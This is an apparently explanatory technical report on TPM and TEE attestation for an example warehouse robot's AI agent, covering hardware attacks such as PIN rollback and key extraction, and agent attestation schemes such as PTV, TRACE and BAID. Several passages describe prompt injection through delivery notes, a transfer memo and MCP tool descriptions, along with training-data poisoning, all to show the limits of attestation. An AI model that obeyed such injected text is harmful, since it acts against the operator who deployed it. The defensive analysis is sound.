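The most serious attack is faulTPM, from 2023. Researchers compromised the security processor that runs AMD's firmware TPM, which exposed the TPM's internal state, including the secrets it was protecting. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026), three of whose authors also worked on faulTPM, explains that AMD's firmware TPM stores its state on a separate flash chip and encrypts it with keys unique to the device. An attacker who controls the security processor can get past that encryption. If the state includes the seed, the attacker can clone R7's identity.

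In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws, found by Intel researchers, in the reference code that manufacturers use as a basis for their own TPMs. The first, described in the group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), comes from poor separation between different kinds of data in the TPM's working memory. According to AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, it could let an attacker get a certificate for a falsified key and use that key to sign false attestations. The second lets an attacker decrypt messages meant for the EK by measuring how long the TPM takes to process them. The flaws have severity scores of 8.5 and 8.3 out of 10. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) notes that the attacker needs privileged access to the TPM's commands. Malware with administrator rights could have that access,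 so the attacker doesn't need to open the machine.

The timing flaw affects RSA keys, so it undermines enrolment if the EK is one. In the May version of Drake's exchange, an attacker who decrypted the registrar's seed could complete the challenge for a key on a laptop, and the registrar would record that key as belonging to R7's chip. In the October version, an attacker who decrypted the registrar's random value could compute the session key and forge the TPM's statement that it had created the AK.

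The attacker can exploit either flaw without learning the EK. They misuse R7's TPM in place and get a falsely certified key that works without R7. With Drake's registry, they would have to do this before R7 enrols, because the registry accepts each fingerprint only once. With a certificate authority that keeps no such record, the attack could also work after R7 enrols.

AMD sent corrected firmware to computer makers between May and August 2026, and each maker has to pass it on to its customers. The fix stops new attacks but doesn't cancel a certificate that an authority has already issued for a false key. An operator who suspects an attack would have to enrol the machine again.

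The third set of findings, from November 2026, concerns guessing PINs. A firmware TPM keeps its encrypted state on the flash chip, so an attacker can copy the state and restore it later without being able to read it. The state includes the number of wrong PINs entered. According to Microsoft's documentation, the TPM locks after 32 wrong attempts and then allows one more every ten minutes. Restoring the old state gives the attacker all 32 attempts again.

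Newer computers try to prevent this with a counter in the flash chip that should only go up. If the saved state doesn't match the counter, the TPM rejects it. Werling and colleagues found two ways around the counter. Flash chips from Winbond, the leading manufacturer, reveal the key that authenticates the counter if the supply voltage drops at the right moment. AMD's processors don't check that the counter actually went up, so a device on the connection can block the increase. Two AMD desktop computers without such a counter accepted an old copy without any further attack, while the three Intel machines without one rejected it.

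For BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, the attack reduces the longest possible search for a six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days:

| | Rate | Time for 1,000,000 PINs |
|---|---|---|
| With the documented lockout | 1 attempt in 10 minutes | 19 years |
| With the old state restored at each restart | 34.1 attempts a minute | 20 days |

The researchers calculated the 20-day figure. In their demonstration on an Intel laptop, they tried 236 PINs, ending with the correct one, in just under seven minutes. The laptop's lockout allowed one attempt every two hours, which is stricter than Microsoft's documentation suggests, and a full search under that limit would take 228 years. For a four-digit PIN in Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, the attack cut the worst-case search time on an AMD laptop from 69 days to 40 hours.

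This attack exposes the PIN and whatever the PIN protects, such as the contents of the disk. It doesn't copy the TPM's seed or keys, but the thief can then use the keys on the laptop itself. R7 is unlikely to have a PIN if it has to restart without a person present. The risk is greater for developers who run coding agents, because Windows Hello can hold passkeys, such as the one that signs an agent's mandate in Ganesan's design. A thief who recovered the PIN from a stolen laptop could sign a broader mandate in the developer's name.

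### Do firmware TPMs deserve the same rank as discrete ones?

Drake's registry puts firmware and discrete TPMs in the same top tier, which suits counting machines. Which type better resists key theft depends on what claim the attacker wants to falsify.

A firmware TPM shares a processor with other security software, and faulTPM showed that a flaw there can expose everything the TPM holds. It also depends on an external flash chip to keep its state current. A discrete TPM has its own permanent memory and avoids both problems, so its key is probably harder for a dishonest contractor to clone.

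But a discrete TPM communicates with the processor over exposed wires. Werling and colleagues point out that attackers can read sensitive data from these wires or reset the chip. A reset can undermine the firmware claim because it returns the boot registers to zero. If the contractor resets only the TPM while R7's altered software keeps running, the contractor can then extend the registers with 120, 45 and 300, and the TPM will sign 366. Firmware TPMs make these attacks harder because their communication stays inside the processor.

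A discrete TPM therefore seems to protect R7's identity better, while a firmware TPM has an advantage in recording how R7 started. Either type could have the August flaws if it is based on the affected reference code. A single tier hides these differences, but Drake's registrar already reads the maker and model from the certificate, so it could pass them to services along with evidence that the TPM has current firmware. A bank could then refuse models with known ways to extract keys, while a chat service might accept all models.

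### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' threat models

The manufacturers fixed the August flaws, which software can exploit, but have mostly declined to take responsibility for physical attacks on TEEs. AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also considers such attacks out of scope, and they advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

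A fair argument for this position is that data centres have guards, locks and cameras, and a customer who trusts the operator mainly needs protection from other customers and remote intruders. Stronger memory encryption would also make large servers slower or limit their protected memory.

The argument fails when the operator is the party being checked. A contractor who runs the server and wants to report approved software while running something else also has physical access to it. Excluding physical attacks removes the most likely attacker from the analysis. Many projects use TEEs so that customers won't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home if it presents a valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, a system that assembles Ethereum transactions into blocks, could extract secret settings and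 profit from other users' trades without detection.

Even a reputable data centre employs people who can reach the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians and contractors with access to server racks, people who tamper with hardware during delivery, and governments that compel a company to grant access.

The flash counters are different because their designers intended them to withstand someone with physical access. Microsoft also requires protection against restored TPM state on many Windows computers. Even so, as of November 2026, none of the companies had committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Winbond was considering a redesign of its chip. AMD had acknowledged the report but had not given a technical assessment, although Werling and colleagues believe a firmware update could make its processors check the counter. Microsoft rated the Windows Hello attack as moderate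 and said it would raise the recommended minimum PIN from four digits to six, which would lengthen the worst-case search from 40 hours to 168 days.

### TEE Anchor: an organisation vouches for its own machines

If hardware can't resist a person with physical access, a verifier can check who has that access. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, lets an organisation certify the processors it manages. It relies on each processor's unique chip ID, which appears in evidence signed by the manufacturer or in the manufacturer's certificates.

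When the organisation installs a server, it checks that evidence, reads the chip ID and signs a certificate containing it. A customer's verifier first carries out ordinary attestation, then compares the chip ID in the attestation evidence with the one in the certificate and rejects the server if they differ. The organisation can revoke a certificate when it sells a server or discovers an attack, without waiting for the processor's manufacturer.

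Certifying chip IDs limits what an attacker can do with a stolen key. Suppose a cloud company has certified chips 12 and 13, and an attacker uses TEE.fail to take the key from chip 71 in their own server. They can sign a report for any software, but Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to chip 71. The cloud company has issued no certificate for that chip, so the verifier rejects the report. The design certifies chip IDs rather than attestation keys because the keys change whenever the processor's security firmware does, and the organisation would have to issue new certificates each time.

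In tests on rented cloud servers, the extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds for Intel TDX and 5.5 for SGX. By comparison, a quote from a physical TPM took about 550 milliseconds in Rezabek and colleagues' scheme for proving that a server is in a data centre. *TEE Anchor* also covers AMD and Arm processors, although the Arm tests used an emulator because suitable hardware wasn't available. Existing alternatives are narrower, since Intel's works only with Intel's TEEs and AMD's is intended for cloud companies that have registered with AMD.

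The certificate shows which organisation claims a processor, but not where the processor is now. If an employee takes a server home, its certificate remains valid until someone notices and revokes it. The design explicitly does not cover attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, whether through poor management or tampering in the supply chain. It is also meant to help against relay attacks, but only if the server's private keys leak through physical attacks and in no other way.

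An intruder who takes over the hypervisor on a certified AMD server could also use a software attack like Mior to forge a report there, and the chip ID would match. The customer therefore still has to check separately whether the processor and its firmware have known flaws.

*TEE Anchor* would be useful for the rented server that runs R7's planning model if the warehouse trusts the cloud company and is worried about outsiders using their own servers. It does much less against a dishonest cloud company, which would be certifying itself. The stock system's record of R7's key does a similar job for the robot, but it can't help if the contractor clones the key from R7's own chip, because the clone has the identity the warehouse approved.

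## What a verified machine does not show about the agent

Suppose nobody has copied R7's keys, no other machine is relaying its answers, and the robot started with approved firmware. Its quote is then true but describes only the machine. R7's agent consists of a program, an AI model, the operator's instructions and any text it has read since it started. The firmware's registers cover none of these, so the agent can go wrong while the toy register still holds the approved value, 366.

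### Four ways for R7's agent to go wrong

Someone with administrator rights could replace the file that holds R7's planning model with an older or deliberately biased one. The firmware never reads that file, so the firmware's measurements don't change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) quotes OPAQUE, a company that sells software for protected computing, as warning that even an owner who has the weights and controls the infrastructure has no proof "that an approved model ran unmodified".

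An attacker could instead edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each task. If R7's prompt limits it to aisles 1 to 10, changing "10" to "40" opens most of the warehouse, again without changing any firmware measurement.

Hostile text, such as an instruction on a delivery note, does not change R7's files or measurements. Slides from a talk, *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), describe a case from June in which text in the memo field of a €0.01 transfer hijacked a banking agent at Bunq.

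Malware on R7 can also bypass the agent and use the TPM to sign its own request. This doesn't change the TPM registers that record the firmware either, and neither does exploiting approved firmware while it is running.

### Measuring the program, model and prompt

R7's operator can continue the chain of measurements beyond the firmware. The kernel hashes the agent's program before running it, and either the kernel or the program then hashes the model's file and the system prompt. Suppose R7 extends these hashes into one of the registers reserved for the operating system, here called the agent register. If the program, model and prompt measure 80, 150 and 33, the toy function from the firmware example takes the register from 0 to 80, then 636, and then 806.

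| What happens on R7 | Firmware register | Agent register |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as approved | 366 | 806 |
| R7 loads a different model, with measurement 151 | 366 | 837 |
| R7 loads an edited prompt, with measurement 34 | 366 | 807 |
| The agent reads hostile text on a delivery note | 366 | 806 |
| Malware in a running program's memory asks the TPM to sign | 366 | 806 |

A verifier that requires both 366 and 806 detects the wrong model and the edited prompt. It misses the hostile text because R7 reads it as ordinary input after taking the measurements. If the malware arrives as a separate program file, the Linux feature IMA, which hashes files before they run, can add an unknown entry to the log.

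As with firmware, altered code can send the TPM a false hash. The kernel therefore has to measure the model itself, or measure the agent's program before that program measures the model. Sokolov suggests using IMA to measure models, and describes Keylime, which keeps checking quotes against reference values, as the existing system closest to his proposal.

*Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft that the American research organisation MITRE released for public review in July, divides the evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the TEE and its firmware, the image layer covers the application as installed, and the runtime layer covers the kernel and processes while they run. Methods for the runtime layer are the least mature. MITRE writes in its announcement, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, that continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely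 undefined".

### Large files and changing text

The model's size is manageable if R7 hashes the model only when loading it. Hashing the 140-gigabyte model in the earlier example takes 14 seconds, which is tolerable at startup but not on every request.

One model can also have several legitimate hashes. Engineers often store the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and this changes the hash even if the model behaves almost the same. Further training also changes the hash, so the verifier needs a reference value for each approved version.

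System prompts are short and easy to hash, but many include the date, the user's name or the current order. R7 would then have a new hash for every task. The operator can measure the fixed part of the prompt separately, which leaves the variable part unchecked.

Registers that accumulate measurements also make frequent changes awkward. If R7 reloads the same approved prompt without restarting, the toy register goes from 806 to 94. A verifier that accepts only 806 will then reject the robot, even though nothing is wrong. To avoid this, the verifier has to replay the event log and check each entry.

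The text an agent reads while it works is even harder to verify. R7 could record a hash of every delivery note, which would help an investigator establish later what the agent had read. But nobody can approve the hash of a note that hasn't been written yet, so the verifier has no reference value to compare it with.

Tools raise similar problems. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where each tool supplies a description for the model to read. Microsoft's *MCP Trust Guide* warns that an attacker can hide instructions in a description, and that descriptions can change silently between sessions. A hash of the approved descriptions and permissions reveals such a change, but it doesn't reveal when a company changes the program behind its tool without changing the description.

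If R7 uses a model on somebody else's server, the robot cannot hash the weights. The server has to supply its own evidence, which raises the same difficulties as attesting rented hardware.

### One model hash, many agents

Suppose R7, R8 and 400 other robots load the same model file and each reports the measurement 150. The model hash identifies a version, much as a firmware hash does, so the stock system still needs R7's fingerprint or key to identify which robot sent a request. Robots with the same hash may also behave differently if, for example, R8 has a different prompt and is allowed to use different tools from R7.

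An approved hash doesn't show that the model is safe either. An individual draft on model attestation, submitted to the IETF in 2026, cites research in which about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to compromise a model. If the publisher didn't notice the compromise, the reference value is the compromised model's hash, and that model passes the check.

### Malware that asks the chip to sign

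A TPM checks whether a program has permission to use a key, not whether the agent's owner would want the request. Malware with the same permissions as R7's agent can open its own connection to the stock system, get a nonce, and write an order for twenty boxes. It then requests a quote that covers the order, just as the agent would. The TPM signs the quote, and the order passes all the stock system's checks.

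*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness for stolen keys. A thief with an agent's key can run different code and sign its output as the agent. Malware on R7 can do the same without stealing the key, but only while it can reach the TPM.

Protecting the key with a password helps little, because R7 has to work without a person present. Its agent must keep the password in a file or in memory, where malware with the same privileges can probably read it. It is better to give the key to a separate program, such as Ganesan's authenticator, which can reject orders outside the limits that a person has signed.

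Even a well-protected signing program can't detect why the agent made a request. If hostile text causes R7's agent to order two boxes from an aisle it is allowed to visit, the order looks like any other.

### Sokolov's experiment with an emulated TPM

Sokolov wanted to link a record of an agent's action with the machine and model that the operator claims to have used. The record, called an action evidence package, lists the action, who authorised it and its outcome. The record is not enough on its own because the software that produces it may be falsifying it. Sokolov compares the record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and the hardware evidence to a sealed flight recorder.

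The experiment ran on one developer's workstation:

1. The program swtpm, which emulates a TPM in software, took the place of a chip.
2. A script extended PCRs 0 to 3 to simulate a measured start. The value it put in PCR 3 was a made-up digest that stood in for the model.
3. The script created an artificial action record and hashed its outcome. It combined this hash with a nonce from the verifier and put the result in the quote's field for outside data.
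4. The emulated TPM signed the quote with an attestation key.
5. A simple verifier checked the signature and the outside data, then compared the registers with a recorded good state.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state and new nonce | Accepted ("Attested") | The signature is valid and the registers match |
| A different model digest in PCR 3 | Model mismatch ("Contested") | The signature is valid but the registers differ |
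| The quote from the accepted case, sent again | Replay ("Expired") | The quote doesn't contain the new nonce |
| A forged outcome presented with the accepted quote | Rejected | The outcome doesn't match the outside data |

Detecting forged outcomes is the most useful thing the binding adds to an ordinary quote. If R7's record says it collected two boxes and someone later changes this to twenty, the record will no longer match the quote. But the forged-outcome test covers only changes made after the TPM has signed. Malware that supplied a false outcome beforehand would get a valid quote for it, because the TPM signs whatever hash it receives. The binding ties an outcome to the state of a machine but does not show that the model produced it.

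Repeating the work might not settle this. Many models choose their words partly at random, so an investigator who gives the same model the same input may get a different answer. Sokolov writes that a repeatable run would require measuring the model's settings and the state of its random number generator. The investigator would also need the same numerical setup, because processors that work in parallel can add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

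The main limitation is that the experiment used an emulated TPM and no real model file, so it did not show how long a large model takes to hash. The action record was also artificial. The verifier compared registers but did not check a manufacturer's endorsement, so it could not have distinguished a genuine chip from the emulator. Sokolov states these limits and calls the result a feasibility demonstration.

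The test also did not examine authorisation. Sokolov's scheme gives each action one of three authorisation results (authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate) and one of three platform results, making nine possible combinations. Every record in the test was authorised by design, so only three combinations occurred. On an ordinary PC, PCR 3 holds the settings of add-in cards' drivers, so a real system would do better to record the model in one of the operating system's registers.

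### PTV: a proof of the enrolled configuration

Sokolov's verifier receives the model's measurement. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) is instead meant to let an agent prove that it runs an approved model and policy without revealing either. PTV is an individual Internet-Draft intended for the Standards Track, and its 5 April 2026 version expired on 7 October.

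The protocol relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An exchange works like this:

1. The service sends a nonce and may add its own requirements.
2. The agent answers with ordinary evidence for routine requests, or with a zero-knowledge proof when the details must stay private. A TPM key or similar hardware ties the answer to the machine.
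3. The verifier checks the answer and reports success, failure or an unclear result.

In Damodaran's prototype, generating a proof took about 187 milliseconds and checking it took less than 5. The proof was smaller than 300 bytes. Damodaran offers these preliminary figures only as an illustration.

Damodaran writes that the agent proves "a task was executed correctly on an authorized model", but the draft's example is the much simpler statement that the hash of the agent's configuration matches an enrolled value. A program could prove that and then give the task to another model. Damodaran doesn't specify which statement the prototype proved, so the prototype's timings aren't evidence that an agent could prove a whole run of a large model so quickly.

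Damodaran acknowledges that PTV does not detect when someone replaces or retrains the model's weights after enrolment. It also does not detect prompt injection, which is the use of hostile text to redirect an agent, or drift in behaviour after an agent shortens its own working notes to save space. If an agent has drifted in this way, a valid PTV attestation is a "false signal" that it still behaves as it did at enrolment.

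The draft can miss a replacement of the model's weights, even though it has an error code for an unapproved model hash and advises high-risk services to ask for a new attestation before each decision. If the model's hash dates from enrolment, the agent can sign that old hash again with a new nonce after somebody has replaced the weights.

The draft includes an optional field for a "behavior fingerprint" but doesn't define how to compute or check one. Damodaran points to separate signed receipts for evidence of what an agent did. PTV can also cover a device without secure hardware by letting a nearby gateway attest for it. The service then has to trust the gateway's information about what the device is running.

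### TRACE: a signed record of rules and tool calls

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for signed records that tie an agent's actions to attested hardware. It does not try to judge the agent's behaviour. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and they introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to the foundation, which would provide neutral governance.

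The announcement also placed the technical work with the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of it from their statements. The software had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. This shows interest, but it isn't a count of users, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's own description, gives a sample record for an agent that processes payments.

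| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's name |
| Model | The provider, model name and version, and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | The type of protected hardware and its measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and whether the system enforced them |
| Data class | How sensitive the data was |
| Tool transcript | The number of tool calls and a hash of their log |
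| Build provenance | Which system built the software, with a hash |
| Appraisal | The verifier's judgement |
| Transparency | The address of an entry in a public register |
| Confirmation key | A public key tied to the record |

The sample has no separate entry for the system prompt or for the text the agent read. Its entry for the model is also less certain than it looks, because the sample names a Claude model and a customer's server could not hash weights that Anthropic doesn't give to customers. Anthropic would have to supply the hash, and the record would need evidence from Anthropic's servers that they used those weights.

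AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes the software that produces such records, a gateway between an agent and its tools that can run inside a TEE. The gateway measures its own code, rules and settings before it handles any calls. It then allows each call, blocks it or removes part of its content, and adds the decision to a log in which every entry depends on the one before. By default, it signs one record per session.

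In the warehouse, if the rules restrict R7 to aisles 1 to 10, the gateway could block an order from aisle 12, whether a wrong model, an edited prompt or hostile text caused it. But if no rule covered doors, the gateway would let R7 take a pallet to the wrong one. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) makes the same point more generally, that attestation shows which policy the gateway loaded but not whether it was the right one. Siddique works for OPAQUE, one of TRACE's main backers, so a main backer accepts this limit.

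The records cover only what happens at the gateway. The project has not yet extended attestation to the server that runs the tool, so a false answer from that server would appear as an ordinary completed call. If R7's agent can reach a tool by another route, the gateway won't record calls made that way.

A service also has to check the gateway's mode and the age of the attestation. In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs forbidden calls but doesn't block them, and under the default settings the attestation may be up to 24 hours old. The service also has to check for hardware evidence, because a gateway running without protected hardware produces a signed record that has none.

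R7 would get a weaker version of this protection. The v0.1 description lists protected hardware from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA but no TPM. The gateway does support TPMs, but AgenTrust rates them as medium assurance and TEEs as high. In July, Siddique wrote that the project had tested its verifier on genuine AMD and Intel evidence but had not yet done the same for the TPM route. With only a TPM, an attacker who controls R7's operating system could alter the gateway in memory after it had measured itself.

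### BAID: the program as the identity

In BAID (Binding Agent ID), which doesn't rely on a hardware fingerprint, Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker may have the agent's private key and control the machine it runs on. The agent identifier therefore includes a commitment to the program, a value that changes if the code changes. It also includes a hash of the agent's security settings, the owner's identifier and a readable name. A blockchain stores these details so that other parties can look them up.

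To authenticate, the agent runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which executes a program and produces a proof that the committed program turned certain inputs into a certain output. An attacker with the agent's key can sign anything but cannot make a valid proof for different code. On R7, malware could get a TPM signature for its own order, but it could not prove that the registered agent program had produced that order.

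The proofs form a chain. One confirms that the operator's face matches a stored template, and the next confirms that the settings match the blockchain record. Each later turn of the conversation adds a proof that also checks the previous one, so an attacker cannot skip or reorder turns. Lin and colleagues measured the computational overhead on an Apple M1 computer.

| Step | Time to make the proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
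|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 15.0 seconds | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Agent's settings | 31.4 seconds | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| First turn | 40.1 seconds | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Second turn | 37.7 seconds | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Third turn | 38.3 seconds | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

Checking the proofs is fast, but generating them is slow for a working robot. If R7's agent took 90 turns in an hour, generating the proofs at 40 seconds each would take the whole hour. The proof also grew by about 250 kilobytes a turn, although the paper's appendix describes its size as constant. At that rate, it would reach about 23 megabytes after 90 turns.

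These proofs don't cover the computation inside a large language model. When the agent uses a remote model, BAID adds zkTLS, a method of proving that a response came from a particular server over a genuine TLS connection. This stops an attacker on the agent's machine from forging the model's answer. zkTLS doesn't show which weights the server used, so a provider could substitute another model without invalidating the proof. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), which builds on BAID, says that proving every reasoning step is "currently too expensive for routine operation" and suggests making some proofs in batches or only after a dispute.

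BAID also does not stop hostile text. If R7's program passes a malicious delivery note to the model and carries out the model's answer as its code requires, the proof is still valid.

The face check is weaker when the attacker controls the machine, because the zkVM can prove that two sets of numbers are similar but not that one of them has just come from a camera. The stored template is in the agent's settings file, so an attacker who can read that file could submit the template as the new image and get a perfect match.

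BAID can prove which program processed a request, but a copy of that program with the same settings on R8 would have the same identifier. R7's quote identifies the chip and the firmware but not the program. A warehouse that needs to identify both the program and the machine could put a hash of the BAID proof in the quote's field for outside data. The TPM's signature would then cover that hash, but a program on R7 could still submit a proof made on another computer.

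## Updates, repairs, moves and privacy

R7 may work in the warehouse for ten years. In that time its manufacturer will release new firmware, parts will break, and the warehouse may sell it. These ordinary events change the firmware hash, the fingerprint or the owner, and the stock system has to distinguish them from attacks.

### One firmware update

Suppose the manufacturer fixes a flaw in R7's main firmware. The firmware's measurement changes from 120 to 121, and the toy register ends at 330 instead of 366. The operator has 402 robots of this model and can restart 30 of them a night, so the update takes 14 nights:

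1. The manufacturer publishes the new reference value. The operator adds 330 to the verifier's list and leaves 366 there.
2. Each night, up to 30 robots install the update and restart. They now report 330, while the rest still report 366.
3. After the last restart, the operator removes 366.

If the operator removes the old firmware's value, 366, from the list after the first night, the 372 robots still waiting for the update will fail the check. But while both values are on the list, an attacker can reinstall the old firmware on R7, and the robot will still pass.

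The verifier can narrow this gap by keeping a record for each robot. Once R7 has reported 330, the verifier stops accepting 366 from R7 but still accepts it from R8. An attacker could still block a robot's update and exploit the old flaw until the operator's deadline. The operator also needs a way to make exceptions, because technicians sometimes have to undo a faulty update.

Sealed keys need similar preparation. Wisehart recommends the TPM command TPM2_PolicyAuthorize, which lets a trusted signer approve new register values. The machine can hold the signing key and approve updates itself, or a central authority can hold it. Central control seems safer for R7, because malware on the robot might otherwise approve its own firmware. An old approval's signature stays valid, so the policy also needs something like a version counter to stop an attacker from reusing the approval for 366.

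### False alarms after ordinary updates

Operating systems change more often than firmware. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that many machines install security patches automatically, and that a verifier cannot tell whether a patch or an attacker changed a file. The paper proposes that updates include signatures for the files they change, so that the verifier can accept a new hash with a trusted signature. It concludes that this eliminates the risk of false alarms, which seems right for files that arrive in signed updates, but not for files that a technician edits by hand.

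Sasaki and colleagues cite a test of Keylime and IMA in which unexpected operating system updates caused healthy machines to fail attestation. Keylime sends a revocation notice when a machine fails attestation, so a false alarm could cut a healthy robot off from other services. The test also revealed five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade IMA.

The inconsistent measurements that Lacko and Švenda found on some Linux systems also interfered with unlocking encrypted disks, so a healthy machine could lose access to its files. Because the systems differ widely, the researchers concluded that each one needs its own analysis.

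These laboratory results show that ordinary updates cause failures, but not how often failures would occur in a working fleet. Even a 1% failure rate would stop about four of the 402 robots after each update. An operator can measure the rate by running the checks for a few weeks without blocking the robots that fail.

Measuring the whole start-up of every machine involves more than maintaining a list of hashes. Wisehart calls it "a tremendous undertaking" because it affects how an organisation builds and distributes its firmware, start-up images and kernels.

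### Replacing a broken mainboard

R7's TPM is on its mainboard, so a new board brings a new endorsement key and a new fingerprint. Drake allows one identity to have several devices, so R7 could keep its name by using a second TPM or a security token as a backup. The backup could not be a key in ordinary software, because a thief could copy that key and take over a hardware-backed name.

To add a device, R7 uses its current key to sign a fresh challenge from the registry, and the new device goes through enrolment. The signed message specifies the exact change and has an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it for a different change. If technicians replace a board that still works, they can enrol the new board before retiring the old one.

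If the board has already failed, the backup has to sign instead. The registry then adds the new board and permanently disables the old one in a single step, and R7 keeps its name and history.

A fleet needs many backup tokens, because each token can support only one identity. Backups for 402 robots would cost $20,100 at an illustrative $50 per token. The operator also has to store them safely, because a burglar who found them all in one cupboard could take control of all 402 identities.

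If R7's board fails and there is no backup, R7 permanently loses control of its name. Drake chose this rule because an attacker could otherwise claim to have lost R7's board and enrol another machine in its place. Proof of ownership, a warranty or a repair receipt cannot replace the missing key.

| Recovery rule | If R7's board fails | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The registrar accepts proof of ownership | R7 keeps its name | Convincing false papers |
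| A backup device can sign | R7 keeps its name if the backup works | Use of R7's chip or the backup |
| No backup exists | R7 loses its name | Use of R7's chip |
| R7 is locked to one chip | R7 loses its name | Continued use of R7's chip |

If 2% of the boards failed each year, the warehouse would lose about eight identities a year without backups. With backup tokens, 5% of which were missing or broken when needed, it would lose about one every two and a half years. For most robots, a carefully stored backup is worth the extra risk of theft. An operator who loses a name can still enrol the repaired robot under a new one and restore its permissions in the warehouse, but outside services will treat it as a new robot.

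### Malware that adds its own backup

These rules could let a thief turn brief access into lasting control. Malware that can use R7's key could add the thief's security token as a backup, then use the token to disable R7's chip. The thief would keep the name even after the owner removed the malware, and the owner would have no device left that could recover the name.

One of Drake's two defences is a "sponsor hold", which the agent can turn on. The registry then refuses to add or disable devices until the agent's registrar releases the hold, perhaps after calling the owner. The registrar can delay a change but cannot make one without the agent's signature. The hold also covers moving to another registrar and permanently retiring the identity. It ends automatically if the registrar loses its accreditation.

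The other defence is the hardware lock, which permanently ties the identity to one device. Malware could still use R7's chip, but could not move the name to another device. The lock has a serious drawback, because no one can undo it or add a replacement, even before a planned repair. A sponsor hold doesn't block locking, so malware might be able to lock R7 without the registrar's release.

In the May version, Drake advised against the lock for industrial vehicles and medical robots, recommending several devices and a designated backup instead. In the October version, Drake suggests that an authority for surgical robots might certify only locked identities. A lock could suit a robot whose certificate applies to only one machine. R7 does a job any robot of its model could do, so the May advice fits it better.

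### Buying a second-hand robot

The registry never releases a fingerprint, even after the owner disables the device or retires the identity. In the May version, Drake explained that this keeps a device's history, "including abuse reports", attached to the hardware if someone tries to enrol it again. Otherwise, an operator with a bad record could retire R7's identity and enrol the same chip as a new agent.

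The rule also affects honest buyers. If the warehouse sells R7 without disabling its chip, the buyer can sign under the name the warehouse gave the robot. To prevent this, the warehouse has to either disable the chip, which requires another active device, or retire the whole identity. Either way, the buyer cannot use R7's TPM to enrol a new identity.

The buyer can still get a hardware-backed identity by connecting a new security token, or can enrol R7 in a lower tier that doesn't depend on its TPM. A service that requires a TPM would refuse both. An operator with a bad record has the same options, so under the permanent rule a fresh start costs about as much as a token, both for that operator and for buyers who have done nothing wrong.

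Even a new robot could have a chip whose fingerprint is already taken in the registry. A registrar might have reserved the fingerprint by mistake or dishonestly, or malware might have enrolled the chip before the owner did. Drake doesn't allow the registry to release the fingerprint then, and relies on accreditation rules to discipline registrars. The registry's public lookup doesn't show fingerprints, so a buyer may discover the problem only when trying to enrol.

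### Agents that move between servers

R7's planning model runs in the cloud, where software rarely stays on one machine. A cloud company may run it on server 12 today and server 13 tomorrow, or start 50 identical copies at a busy time and stop most of them an hour later. If the planner's name depended on a server's TPM, every move would require a registry change, and the old server might shut down before it could sign that change.

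Drake's registry could give all 50 copies one name, since Drake writes that an identity belongs to an independently accountable actor, not to each running copy of a program. But registering and then disabling a device for every short-lived copy would be awkward, and the registry has to limit the number of devices per identity.

Novak and Birkholz (2026), in *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads*, propose a different basis for the name. Their Internet-Draft, whose April version expired on 16 October, covers programs that are interchangeable from a client's point of view and run inside TEEs. The copies share code, security settings and any other property that matters to the service, such as the country in which they run. They also share one signing key:

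1. The planner's owner chooses its name and works out what attestation result an approved copy should produce.
2. A protected key store creates a signing key, encrypts it with a second key, and sets a rule that only a copy with the approved result may receive the second key.
3. A certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public signing key to the planner's name.
4. A new copy starts with the certificate and the encrypted signing key. It creates a temporary key pair and includes the public half in its attestation evidence.
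5. The verifier checks the evidence and returns a signed result. The key store compares the result with its rule, then encrypts the second key so that only this copy can read it.
6. The copy decrypts the signing key and can now act under the planner's name.

A copy can do this on any suitable server, so the planner can move freely, but the shared signature no longer reveals which copy or machine acted. The proposal also offers no way to count or limit the copies.

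The shared key is the main weakness, because a leak from one copy compromises them all. Novak and Birkholz call this "break-one-break-all". An attacker could pick the server that is easiest to reach and, for example, read the key from its memory, as in TEE.fail. The owner would then have to revoke the certificate and give every copy a new key. Separate keys for different data centres would limit the damage. With 50 copies spread evenly over five data centres, one leak would expose the key of ten copies instead of 50.

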